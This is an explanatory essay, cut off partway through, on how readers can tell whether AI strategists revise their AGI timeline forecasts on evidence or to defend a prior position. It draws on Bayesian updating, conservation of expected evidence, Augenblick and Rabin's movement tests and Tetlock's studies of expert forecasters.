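# How to tell whether AI strategists revise their views on evidence or defend a commitment

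## The forecasts and plans being revised

AI strategists publish forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people, and plans for what companies and governments should do about it. They include independent forecasters, heads of AI companies, academics and campaigners for a halt to AI development. Many have changed their published views since 2024, and anyone who relies on those views has to judge whether a strategist was responding to evidence or protecting a position they had already taken.

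The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon outdo people at everything. By November 2025 Kokotajlo was writing that events were running somewhat slower than the story, and that his forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" at its launch, responded in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He complained that the United States had built its AI policy on an idea that never had sound analysis behind it. In January 2026 a Guardian story, which also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*,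 reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident of 2027 and that reporters had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the midpoint of a new one. A supporter can read this as honesty, since the forecasters published numbers, moved them and explained why. One reader thanked them in a comment for "giving clarity especially given the headlines". A critic can read the same post as an attempt to rescue the forecast, because most people learned only after the date slipped that the year in the title *AI 2027* was not quite the forecast. Both readings are plausible, but the team has since moved its dates earlier, twice by a wide margin, which complicates them.

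### Revisions, updates and defences

A revision is any public change in a forecast, a definition or a premise, whatever its cause. It is a genuine update if evidence caused it and contrary evidence would have moved the view the other way. The second condition matters most, because someone who would have found reasons to say "2030" however 2025 had gone has not learned anything from 2025, even if the reasons are true. A commitment-preserving defence is a reply to contrary evidence whose main effect is to stop people from counting a position as wrong.

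Some cases are hard to classify under these definitions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the team's previous forecast, and attributes more of the change to better modelling than to new observations. Finding a mistake in one's own model is a good reason to revise, but it is hard for outsiders to check because they can't see which mistakes the modeller looked for. A defence can also be correct. The complaint about the newspapers' arithmetic was right, even though it also protected the team's reputation. The label therefore describes how a reply affects the score, not whether the person is sincere.

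It helps to ask whether a revision changes a core premise, which is a claim the plan depends on, or an auxiliary assumption, which is a supporting claim that can change without anyone abandoning the plan. In its clarification, the AI Futures Project listed, among the beliefs it had kept, that AGI (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for broadly human-level AI) and superintelligence will eventually arrive and might arrive soon. The year of arrival is an auxiliary assumption, and it can change a lot without changing that premise.

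Strategists' motives are mostly invisible, but readers can apply four tests to the public record. The tests follow from what probability theory requires of anyone who learns from evidence.

- Predictions written down in advance: the strategist published a pre-registered prediction, meaning one that appeared before the outcome with a date and a rule for deciding whether it came true.
- Equal responsiveness: good news for the position and equally strong bad news move the forecast by similar amounts in opposite directions.
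- Stable definitions: the milestone means the same thing after the revision as it did before, or the strategist announces the change and restates the old forecast in the new terms.
- Passed deadlines: when the date arrives without the event, the strategist acknowledges the miss and explains what it changes.

The AI Futures Project's work provides examples for several of these tests. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reviewed the scenario's first year and estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They could calculate this only because the scenario's numerical predictions had already been published. A less favorable example, for the definitions test, is the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which announced in August 2026 that the team's forecasts would from then on assume development as fast as is technically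 feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Earlier supporting documents had implied the opposite, though some of the forecasters had been making the new assumption all along. The announcement matters because such a change can alter what a forecast date means even when beliefs about the technology stay the same.

### What a date in a forecast means

A timeline is a probability distribution over when a stated milestone will arrive. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, put the chance that coding would be automated at 10% by the middle of 2027, 50% by the middle of 2032, and 90% by 2085. Headlines have room for only one of these dates, and choosing which one to report causes problems.

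A forecast's median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and its mode is the single most likely year. In a distribution with a long tail of late dates, the mode comes before the median, often by years. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 9% to 2030, and spreads the other half thinly over the rest of the century. Her mode is 2027 and her median is the end of 2030. She can truthfully give either as her forecast, but a reporter who hears the mode in one interview and the median in the next will write that she has pushed her forecast back by almost four years.

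When *AI 2027* launched, Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028. Co-author Scott Alexander disclosed this in the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and said the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's mode "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of things going at least that quickly. The scenario's first footnote, as quoted in a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, also describes the story as "something like our mode", with medians somewhat later.

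The disclosure was there from the first day, but it was not very clear. In the text of the scenario that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a passage about AI overtaking all humans in the course of 2027 describes this as "roughly our median guess". That may refer only to the speed of the change once it begins, but a careful reader could easily take it for the date. More than a year later, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland still allowed that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode". The difference affects how far the forecast appears to have slipped. Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was December 2030, which is about three and a half years later than the middle of 2027 but about two and a half years later than his actual median at publication.

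The AI Futures Project uses three recurring milestones in its forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as the point at which a company building AGI would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone covers research as a whole. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work.

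The order reflects the team's theory of how AI progress would go. Automated coding lets a laboratory run its experiments sooner, but someone must still choose which experiments to run, a skill the team calls research taste. Once AI matches the best humans at that too, it can improve itself without them. How soon it then reaches TED-AI depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's medians were late 2029 for AC and December 2030 for TED-AI, while Lifland's were 2032 and January 2035. Quoting Lifland's AC date as his date for AGI would make his AGI forecast look more than two years earlier than it is.

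The AI Futures Project treats AGI as equivalent to TED-AI. Others define AGI differently or never define it, which makes their forecasts harder to compare. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the team cites, the median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

### The camps and where they started

The short-timeline forecasters initially disagreed more than that label suggests. Kokotajlo earned his reputation with "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post whose description of the following years held up unusually well. His median for AGI was 2027 throughout 2024. Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, began 2024 with a median of 2038. By the launch of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo had moved to 2028 and Lifland to 2031. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated the growth of computing power and algorithmic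 efficiency in his essay series "Situational Awareness" and found it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

Laboratory leaders spoke more loosely. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI writing in February 2025 that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying that the milestone "could come as early as 2026". No outcome could falsify the first statement, and hardly any could falsify the second. Anthropic itself was more specific in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", Amodei's preferred term, in late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a reply from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, the writer gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished for more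 precision and for intermediate predictions. Under the writer's own sharper definition, the forecast had about a 6% chance of coming true. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a later date than his rivals, saying in the spring of 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave the earliest. In April 2024 he expected AI smarter than the smartest human probably in 2025, and within two years in any case.

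Sceptics of near-term AGI doubt the method as much as the date. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Because he said "just", an early AGI might not refute his claim if the system contained enough besides a scaled-up LLM. Many academics shared his doubts about scaling. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Marcus also committed himself on timing, giving *AI 2027* "some very small probability" and expecting no AGI this decade.

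"AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and institutions take that long to absorb a new technology, however good it is. A striking laboratory result is therefore weaker evidence against their view than against LeCun's. Fast adoption where the stakes are high would count against it.

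Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect catastrophe by default. Their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence made with anything like present techniques would kill everyone, so governments should stop its development by international agreement. This claim is conditional and has no date, so a year of slow or fast AI progress doesn't count against it, and the test of passed deadlines barely applies.

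### The events behind the revisions

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produced much of the evidence that these strategists argue over. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with about a 50% success rate. It also measures uplift, which is how many times faster people work with AI help than without it.

- June 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes "Situational Awareness".
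- April 2025: the AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2027*.
- July 2025: METR publishes a trial in which experienced software developers worked more slowly with AI tools while believing that they had worked faster.
- August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5, whose time horizon Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives as 2 hours 17 minutes.
- Early 2026: coding agents spread quickly, and Anthropic's Claude Code passes $2.5 billion in annualised revenue by early February, nine months after its release.
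- November 2026: METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appears; Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives the pace as about twice that of a year earlier.

Forecasters' dates tended to move together over this period. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows a group of them moving towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024 and towards later ones in 2025, when only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if forecasters were updating on the same evidence, but they could also produce it by influencing one another. Lifland, for example, could not fully recall why his median had moved earlier, to 2035, in mid-2024, but thought it was at least partly from "spending a bunch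 of time around people with shorter timelines".

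## What probability theory requires of honest updating

Probability theory allows people to start with very different views about AI but restricts how those views can change. Readers can check whether published numbers meet some of these restrictions. This helps a little in judging whether forecasters are learning from events or from one another, which readers can't tell from dates alone.

### How far evidence should move a forecast

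Bayes' rule is the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change how confident someone is in the claim, however striking the evidence looks.

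Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will automate coding by the end of 2028, and a laboratory is about to release a model. She thinks the model has an 80% chance of doing well on a certain test if her claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. A strong result is four times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies her odds by 4, from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%. A weak result is a quarter as likely if the claim is true, so it lowers her odds to 1:16, just under 6%. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the same numbers, without the AI story, to illustrate Bayesian updating.

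The strong result moves her up by 30 percentage points and the weak one moves her down by 14, although they are equally strong evidence. The test of equal responsiveness therefore has to use odds, which the strong result multiplies by four and the weak one divides by four. A reader who compared percentage points would wrongly conclude that she responded more to good news than to bad.

Augenblick and Rabin describe common errors in the same terms. They model confirmation bias as giving too much weight to one's earlier odds. If the forecaster squares her earlier odds before multiplying, a weak result lowers her forecast to about 1.5%, and a strong result leaves it at 20%. She behaves much like someone defending a commitment to the view that coding won't be automated soon, because she looks at every result but changes her forecast only when the result supports that view.

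### Conservation of expected evidence

Before the test result arrives, the forecaster can work out how it might change her estimate. By her own numbers, there is a 32% chance of a strong result, which would move her to 50%, and a 68% chance of a weak one, which would move her to about 6%. The weighted average of those two outcomes is 20%, the same as her current estimate.

This always happens. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence, and let P(H|E) be the probability of the claim once the evidence is in. If H is true, it is true either with E or without it, so:

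P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the forecaster's possible later probabilities, each weighted by how likely it is. Today's probability therefore equals the average of tomorrow's. Yudkowsky (2007) named this result "conservation of expected evidence". If the forecaster expects her probability to average 30% after the test, she already has reason to say 30%.

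Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described the logic of their trials in 1631. If the accused woman was afraid in prison, her fear proved her guilt. If she was calm, that proved it too, because witches put on a bold front. Fear and calm can't both be evidence of guilt, because if the guilty are more likely than the innocent to be afraid, they must be less likely to be calm. But anyone following a single trial heard only half of this reasoning, which Yudkowsky says is why scientists write down their predictions in advance. A strategist makes the same error if he would treat an impressive new model as proof of danger and a disappointing one as proof that laboratories are hiding their best work. Readers can detect this only if he said beforehand what each result would mean.

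The rule restricts only the average revision, though people often misremember it as a ban on changing one's mind in a predictable direction. The forecaster above has a 68% chance of revising downwards and can consistently say so in advance, because the less likely upward revision is larger. Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the extreme case of someone who is nearly sure of a universal law. Almost every day she finds no counterexample and becomes slightly surer, which balances the small chance that she finds one and abandons the law.

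The same thing happens in ordinary forecasting. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, imagines someone who in January 2022 gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. If she has good reasons for thinking he is ahead, she should expect the next piece of news to favour him too. She might go to 63% if it does and 54% if it doesn't, changes that average out to zero if good news is twice as likely as bad. If the good news keeps coming, her forecasts will climb steadily, and a suspicious reader may think she was too slow. Yudkowsky has mocked people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". Lewis quotes this remark to disagree with it, and Yudkowsky's own derivation supports Lewis.

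A strategist deserves little credit just because others later moved towards his view. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the crowd says 90%, and nine of the ten events happen. Someone who said 99% every time would see the crowd move towards him nine times out of ten. He would still score worse than the crowd, because he would lose more points relative to it on the one miss than he gained on the other nine questions.

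A harder case is Yudkowsky's remark that, after learning more about a subject, he realised almost any fact would have moved him in the same direction. One reader worried, in *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* (2022), that this broke Yudkowsky's own rule. It would have done so if he had known this at the time and left his probability unchanged. Since he realised it only afterwards, the remark amounts to admitting that his earlier probability was wrong.

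### What happens when a year passes without the event

The passage of time alone can make a forecast about a date drift steadily. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster publishes the following distribution for the arrival of AGI, on some fixed definition. The right-hand column shows what she should believe two years later if AGI has not arrived and she has learned nothing else.

| Year of arrival | Forecast at the start of 2025 | Forecast at the end of 2026 |
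|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10% | ruled out |
| 2026 | 15% | ruled out |
| 2027 | 20% | 26.7% |
| 2028 | 15% | 20% |
| 2029 | 10% | 13.3% |
| Later | 30% | 40% |

She gets the new figures by removing 2025 and 2026 and dividing each remaining probability by 75%, their total. This is Bayes' rule. Non-arrival by the end of 2026 was certain under every later arrival date, so it gives no reason to prefer one of those dates to another.

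Her median was in 2028, because the first three years add up to 45% and the first four to 60%. After rescaling, 2027 and 2028 add up to only 46.7%, so the median is now in 2029. The mode is still 2027, as long as she spreads the "later" share thinly. A newspaper could truthfully report that she had put her date back by a year, but a later median is not by itself a rescue, because it can move without any change in her opinions about the technology.

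The median can even move back by more than a year in a single year. If each year's probability is spread evenly across its months, the forecaster's median moves from about the end of April 2028 to the end of March 2029, a slip of eleven months over two years without AGI. Suppose that 2027 also passes without AGI, and that she had spread her "later" 30% evenly over the 2030s. Her median then moves to around the end of October 2030, a slip of nineteen months in one year. The long tail she published in 2025 already committed her to these shifts, though to a critic the date will seem always just out of reach.

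The forecaster's updates still satisfy conservation of expected evidence. She began with a 60% probability of AGI by the end of 2028. She gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive within two years, which would raise that probability to 100%, and a 75% chance that it would not, which would lower the probability to 46.7%. Weighted by their chances, these two results average 60%. After two years without AGI, her probability of arrival in 2027 rose from 20% to 26.7%.

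As years pass without AGI, a forecaster can correctly become less confident that it will come this decade while thinking it more likely to come next year. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) analyses a similar case, the search for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk and is equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven, both chances are 33%.

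Whether the chance of AGI in the coming year rises after a year without it depends on the distribution the forecaster began with. Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy updates a family of models on the failure to develop AGI by 2020. The research group Epoch AI explains that the modeller has to choose how fast a year without AGI should lower the estimate for the next one, and the year from which to start counting failures. One candidate is 1956, when researchers met at Dartmouth and began to work on AI in earnest. The forecaster in the table instead assumes that the technology is maturing, so that AGI, if it has not yet arrived, is more likely to arrive in each of the next few years than in the year before. Neither pattern is irrational, but she should choose one before the years go by.

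Publishing the whole distribution lets readers separate the effect of time passing from the effect of other evidence. In the old forecast, the probabilities of AGI arriving in 2027 and in 2028 were in the ratio 4 to 3, and waiting alone does not change that ratio. If the new forecast has a different ratio, readers can ask what else changed it. The ratio usually should change, because a year brings more evidence than the absence of AGI. For example, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) reports a lower probability partly because unusually fast progress, which the forecaster had thought quite plausible, did not occur. Rescaling the remaining probabilities also changes the forecast too little if the published figures came straight from a model the forecaster only partly trusts, since a missed date is also evidence against the model.

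### Movement should come with certainty

Augenblick and Rabin devised a test of rationality that works even if nobody knows what evidence a forecaster saw. They measure a probability's movement as the sum of its squared changes. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current probability, which is highest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. She may change her mind a lot, but on average she should become more certain as she does.

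The proof takes one line of algebra. When a forecast moves from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). The forecaster already knows p, and p − q averages zero by conservation of expected evidence, so the expression averages zero. If she will eventually learn the answer, her expected total movement equals her starting uncertainty, p(1 − p). For example, someone forecasting whether two coin tosses will both land heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. Her total movement is 5/16 if the first toss is heads, whatever the second toss is, and 1/16 if the first is tails, for an average of 3/16.

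Now take an invented forecaster who gives five successive probabilities that AI will automate coding by the end of 2028.

| Probability | Change | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | | | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 |
| 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.1275 |
| 0.30 | +0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.21 |
| 0.60 | +0.30 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Her movement adds up to 0.145. Her uncertainty was 0.24 at both the start and the end, so the reduction is 0. She has changed her mind four times and, by her own account, knows no more than when she started. The forecasters in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* reversed direction in much the same way, which may suggest that they were following fashion but does not prove it.

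A single case in which movement and uncertainty reduction differ proves very little, because for a rational observer the two are equal only on average. In another of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, a rational observer starts at 50% and sees two signals, each of which is right three times in four. In three cases out of eight the signals conflict and she ends up back at 50%, with movement (the sum of her squared changes in probability) of 0.125 and no reduction in uncertainty. In the other five cases she moves less and becomes much surer, which brings the averages back into balance.

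A single series of forecasts has to move far more than forecasts normally do before we can reject it as honest updating. Augenblick and Rabin prove that an honest updater who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69, and they suspect that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. The invented forecaster started at 40%, for which their formula gives a cutoff of about 2.6. Even if coding is not automated in time and she drops from 60% to zero, her total will be only about 0.5.

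Updating too little is even harder to detect from one series of probabilities. They imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. If he never makes one, a rational observer's confidence that he will win rises from 50% to 100% in tiny daily steps, and the sum of the squared changes is close to zero. So a strategist whose confidence rises slowly year after year may be ignoring contrary evidence, or may be updating correctly as time passes without an event that would count against their view.

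The averages become informative when there are many series. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main statistical test only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about 21 series like the invented one. The series would also need to be reasonably independent. A forecaster's probabilities for automated coding by 2027, by 2028 and by 2029 will all jump on the same day, so counting them as three series would exaggerate the evidence.

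When the pair had enough data, they found that excess movement was common even among people with no AI plan to defend. In the predictions that more than three thousand forecasters made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, they found about 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. Forecasters who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in experiments and market data, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A strategist who overreacts to a minor benchmark and underreacts to a major one may therefore be making this common mistake rather than defending a commitment.

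A bigger obstacle is that people tend to publish AI forecasts as dates instead of probabilities. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, which gives a scale for judging whether a change is large. Expected dates have no such limits, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however wild, could be likely for some rational forecaster. Testing such a sequence requires also knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. Medians are worse, because conservation of expected evidence doesn't apply to them, as the deadline example showed. For the test to be usable, a forecaster would have to keep giving probabilities for the same events by the same dates.

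### Foreseeing your own alarm

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that people, himself included, expected new AI models to improve, yet became much more worried when they did. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he argues that they could have reached much of this worry earlier. In his example, you are 80% sure that GPT-6, a hypothetical model at the time, will be "scary smart", and you would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your probability of catastrophe today should then be 42%. If you say 10% because nothing around you feels frightening yet, your probabilities are inconsistent.

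Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. In a report on AI risk, he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. These numbers imply that if such AI did arrive, he would put the risk at only about 8%. When he reflected on this, he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

Conservation of expected evidence limits how often a consistent person's probability can rise sharply. Nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability will grow x-fold, because that outcome alone would pull the average of their possible future probabilities above their current one. Someone at 1% should therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Similarly, a pessimist who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%, because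 their probability of avoiding it would have to grow 100-fold.

This argument works only if your later self is the better judge. A person with a phobia of flying knows she will think a crash likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't adopt that estimate at home. Carlsmith grants that whether to trust your later self is a judgement call. He mostly trusts his future self about AI because it will have seen more, and he would also defer to it if it turned out to be calmer. Someone who thinks frightening demonstrations cloud people's judgement could reasonably decide not to defer to their future self.

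Some predictable worry is also legitimate. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which you are on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign in a mile. You will probably see no sign, and your risk will go up to 10%, even though you still expect to survive. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe is in much the same position, and should expect to grow more worried as it approaches. But the missing sign justifies an increase of only 2 percentage points, so it can't explain a jump to 50%.

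Carlsmith is unsure whether new evidence justified his own jump from 5%. He advises people in that position to "just say oops" and adopt the better number, even if they look inconsistent, so his limits on updating don't justify stubbornness. But a strategist who correctly predicted a model's abilities and still became far more alarmed when it arrived has mainly found an error in his earlier estimate, and it helps readers if he says so. Carlsmith is more critical of a remark he overheard in 2018, when someone worried about AI said he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori ones for comfort, which meant that experience could only make him more worried.

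### What these tests cannot detect

A forecaster can update correctly from a bad starting point. Suppose one person gives a claim a 1% probability and another gives it 50%, and both then see four independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. The first ends at 72% and the second at 99.6%. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, but only the first still has serious doubts. More evidence would bring their estimates together, but for a one-off event such as the arrival of AGI, enough may not come in time. The best check on a starting point is the person's record of forecasts on many other questions, which shows whether the things they called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time.

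Augenblick and Rabin's test also misses errors in moves that start at 50%, because (2p − 1)(p − q) is zero there whatever q is. Someone who always went from 50% to 75% would pass, even though she could plainly have started higher. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. In sports betting markets, the pair found overreaction early in a match and underreaction late, and the totals nearly balanced.

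For judging strategists, the most serious gap in Augenblick and Rabin's test is that it doesn't detect selective reading. A person who never looks at some kinds of evidence but responds correctly to the rest has the same statistical record as someone who had no access to those kinds. Augenblick and Rabin consider this partly a strength, since anyone can miss a signal, but they add that missing glaring evidence may be different. A campaigner who reads only about AI failures, or an executive who reads only his own laboratory's results, could pass the test for years.

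Readers can partly correct for selective evidence themselves. Demski advises them to estimate how convincing a case they would expect from someone who was picking the evidence, and then to compare the actual case with that estimate. An argument that looks good but is weaker than expected counts against the claim. Silence is also evidence when someone reports only good news. If a strategist posts every benchmark result that shows fast progress and none that shows slow progress, a month without posts is a reason to think that progress was slow.

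## How experts have responded to failed predictions

Much of the evidence on how experts react to failed predictions comes from the study of world politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political specialists in the 1980s and went back to them once he knew the outcomes. Most of those who had been wrong barely changed their views, and the reasons they gave for this were often hard to refute.

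### Near misses

Tetlock's *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998) deals with claims that history almost went another way. He asked historians and analysts of world politics how far they accepted some general theories. One was that when a state threatens to become too powerful, other states combine against it, which implies that Hitler was bound to lose. Tetlock then gave them scenarios in which Hitler might have won, such as one in which Germany could have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept bombing airfields and radar stations. The experts rated whether the initial change could have happened, whether it would have led to the stated result, and whether that result would have changed world history much.

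Experts who held a theory were more sceptical, on all three counts, of near misses that threatened it. They seldom denied that the first step was possible. More often they accepted the whole scenario but argued that other forces would soon have returned events to their actual course. Tetlock called this the "I was not almost wrong" defence.

Experts whose forecasts had failed became much more inclined to argue that the outcome they predicted had almost happened, a defense Tetlock called "I was almost right". Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would grow more authoritarian over the next five years. They later pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue or harden, and they argued that it would have done so without two exceptional men, de Klerk and Mandela.

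Neither defence proves bias. An expert's belief in the theory may lead her to doubt that Göring's choices mattered, or she may accept the theory because she has studied such choices and found that they seldom matter. To separate these possibilities, Tetlock measured each expert's need for closure, which is a preference for quick, definite answers and a reluctance to reconsider them. He used eight questionnaire items, such as whether the expert disliked questions with many possible answers. He also asked the experts whether the twentieth century had to be so violent, and had coders score the replies from 1 to 7 for how well they combined opposing causes. The two measures largely agreed, so he merged them.

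Experts with a high need for closure, meaning a strong preference for definite answers, used both defences more. That preference isn't evidence about the Luftwaffe, so if it predicts what people conclude about the Luftwaffe, something besides the evidence is probably influencing them. Tetlock cautioned that the correlation doesn't show which group was nearer the truth, because people who are comfortable with ambiguity may be too ready to agree that anything could have happened. He also noted that it doesn't show which of the experts with a high need for closure were biased.

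In a 1999 follow-up, Tetlock found that experts who had been more confident in a failed forecast offered more defences of it. Those who defended themselves strongly tended to keep their confidence, while the others tended to lower theirs. We would expect this if experts were using the defences to protect their beliefs, although an expert with a sound defence also has less reason to change her mind.

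### Bets on one's own theory

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a much larger study, which collected some 28,000 predictions from some 280 anonymous experts (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). The experts typically divided the probability among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. On average, they did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that projected recent trends.

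Good forecasters differed from bad ones in their style of thinking, but little in their experience or political ideology. Tetlock described two styles, using names borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything, with great confidence. Foxes, who draw on many ideas, some of them in conflict, and hedge their predictions, forecast better. Most people fall somewhere between the two extremes.

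Tetlock's "reputational bets" are the part of the study most relevant to judging revisions. An expert first estimated how likely her own understanding of a situation was to be correct, compared with a rival's. She then estimated how likely a given outcome was if she was right and if the rival was right. By Bayes' rule, these estimates determine how much the outcome should change her confidence in her view. Once the outcome was known, Tetlock asked again how confident she was and compared the actual change with the one her estimates implied.

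*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, reports that when events surprised experts, foxes revised their views by about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs revised their views in the wrong direction. When experts' forecasts came true, hedgehogs revised their views by 80% of the prescribed amount and foxes by 60%, according to *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary for investors.

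Suppose an expert is 75% sure of her own view. She gives an event an 80% chance if she is right and a 20% chance if her rival is right. The table applies Tetlock's averages to her confidence in her view.

| | Bayes' rule | Typical fox | Typical hedgehog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| After a failed prediction | 43% | 56% | 69% |
| After a successful prediction | 92% | 85% | 89% |
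| After one success and then one failure of equal strength | 75% | 70% | 85% |

The fox adjusts too little, but about equally so after successes and failures, and would roughly pass the test of equal responsiveness. The hedgehog adjusts well after a success but hardly at all after a failure. After one hit and one miss, she is 10 points more confident than when she began. If she kept alternating hits and misses, her confidence would keep rising, even though she could point to a revision she had made at each step.

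One weakness of the comparison is that the prescribed change depends on the expert's own earlier estimates. Someone who carelessly says that an election will be a decisive test of her theory, and later sees that it wasn't much of a test, will look stubborn even though she has only corrected a mistake. Such mistakes could explain some of the shortfall for both foxes and hedgehogs, but it is harder to see why they would shrink hedgehogs' response to failure so much more than their response to success.

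Reputational bets can be used on a named individual only if that person states how likely an event would be if their own view of the world was right, and how likely if it was wrong. Collins notes that few of Tetlock's experts considered the second probability unprompted. An AI strategist who publishes a 70% chance of some milestone by 2028 has said what he expects, but not how much a miss should lower his confidence in his theory. If the people he disagrees with also put the chance at 70%, a miss should not change his confidence in his theory relative to theirs. Gardner and Tetlock proposed that advocates on both sides of a policy debate state beforehand what outcomes they expect and under what conditions they would say "I was wrong".

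### The defences

LeCompte lists seven defences that Tetlock's experts used when a forecast failed:

- The timing was off, and the event will still happen.
- It was a close call, and the predicted outcome nearly came about.
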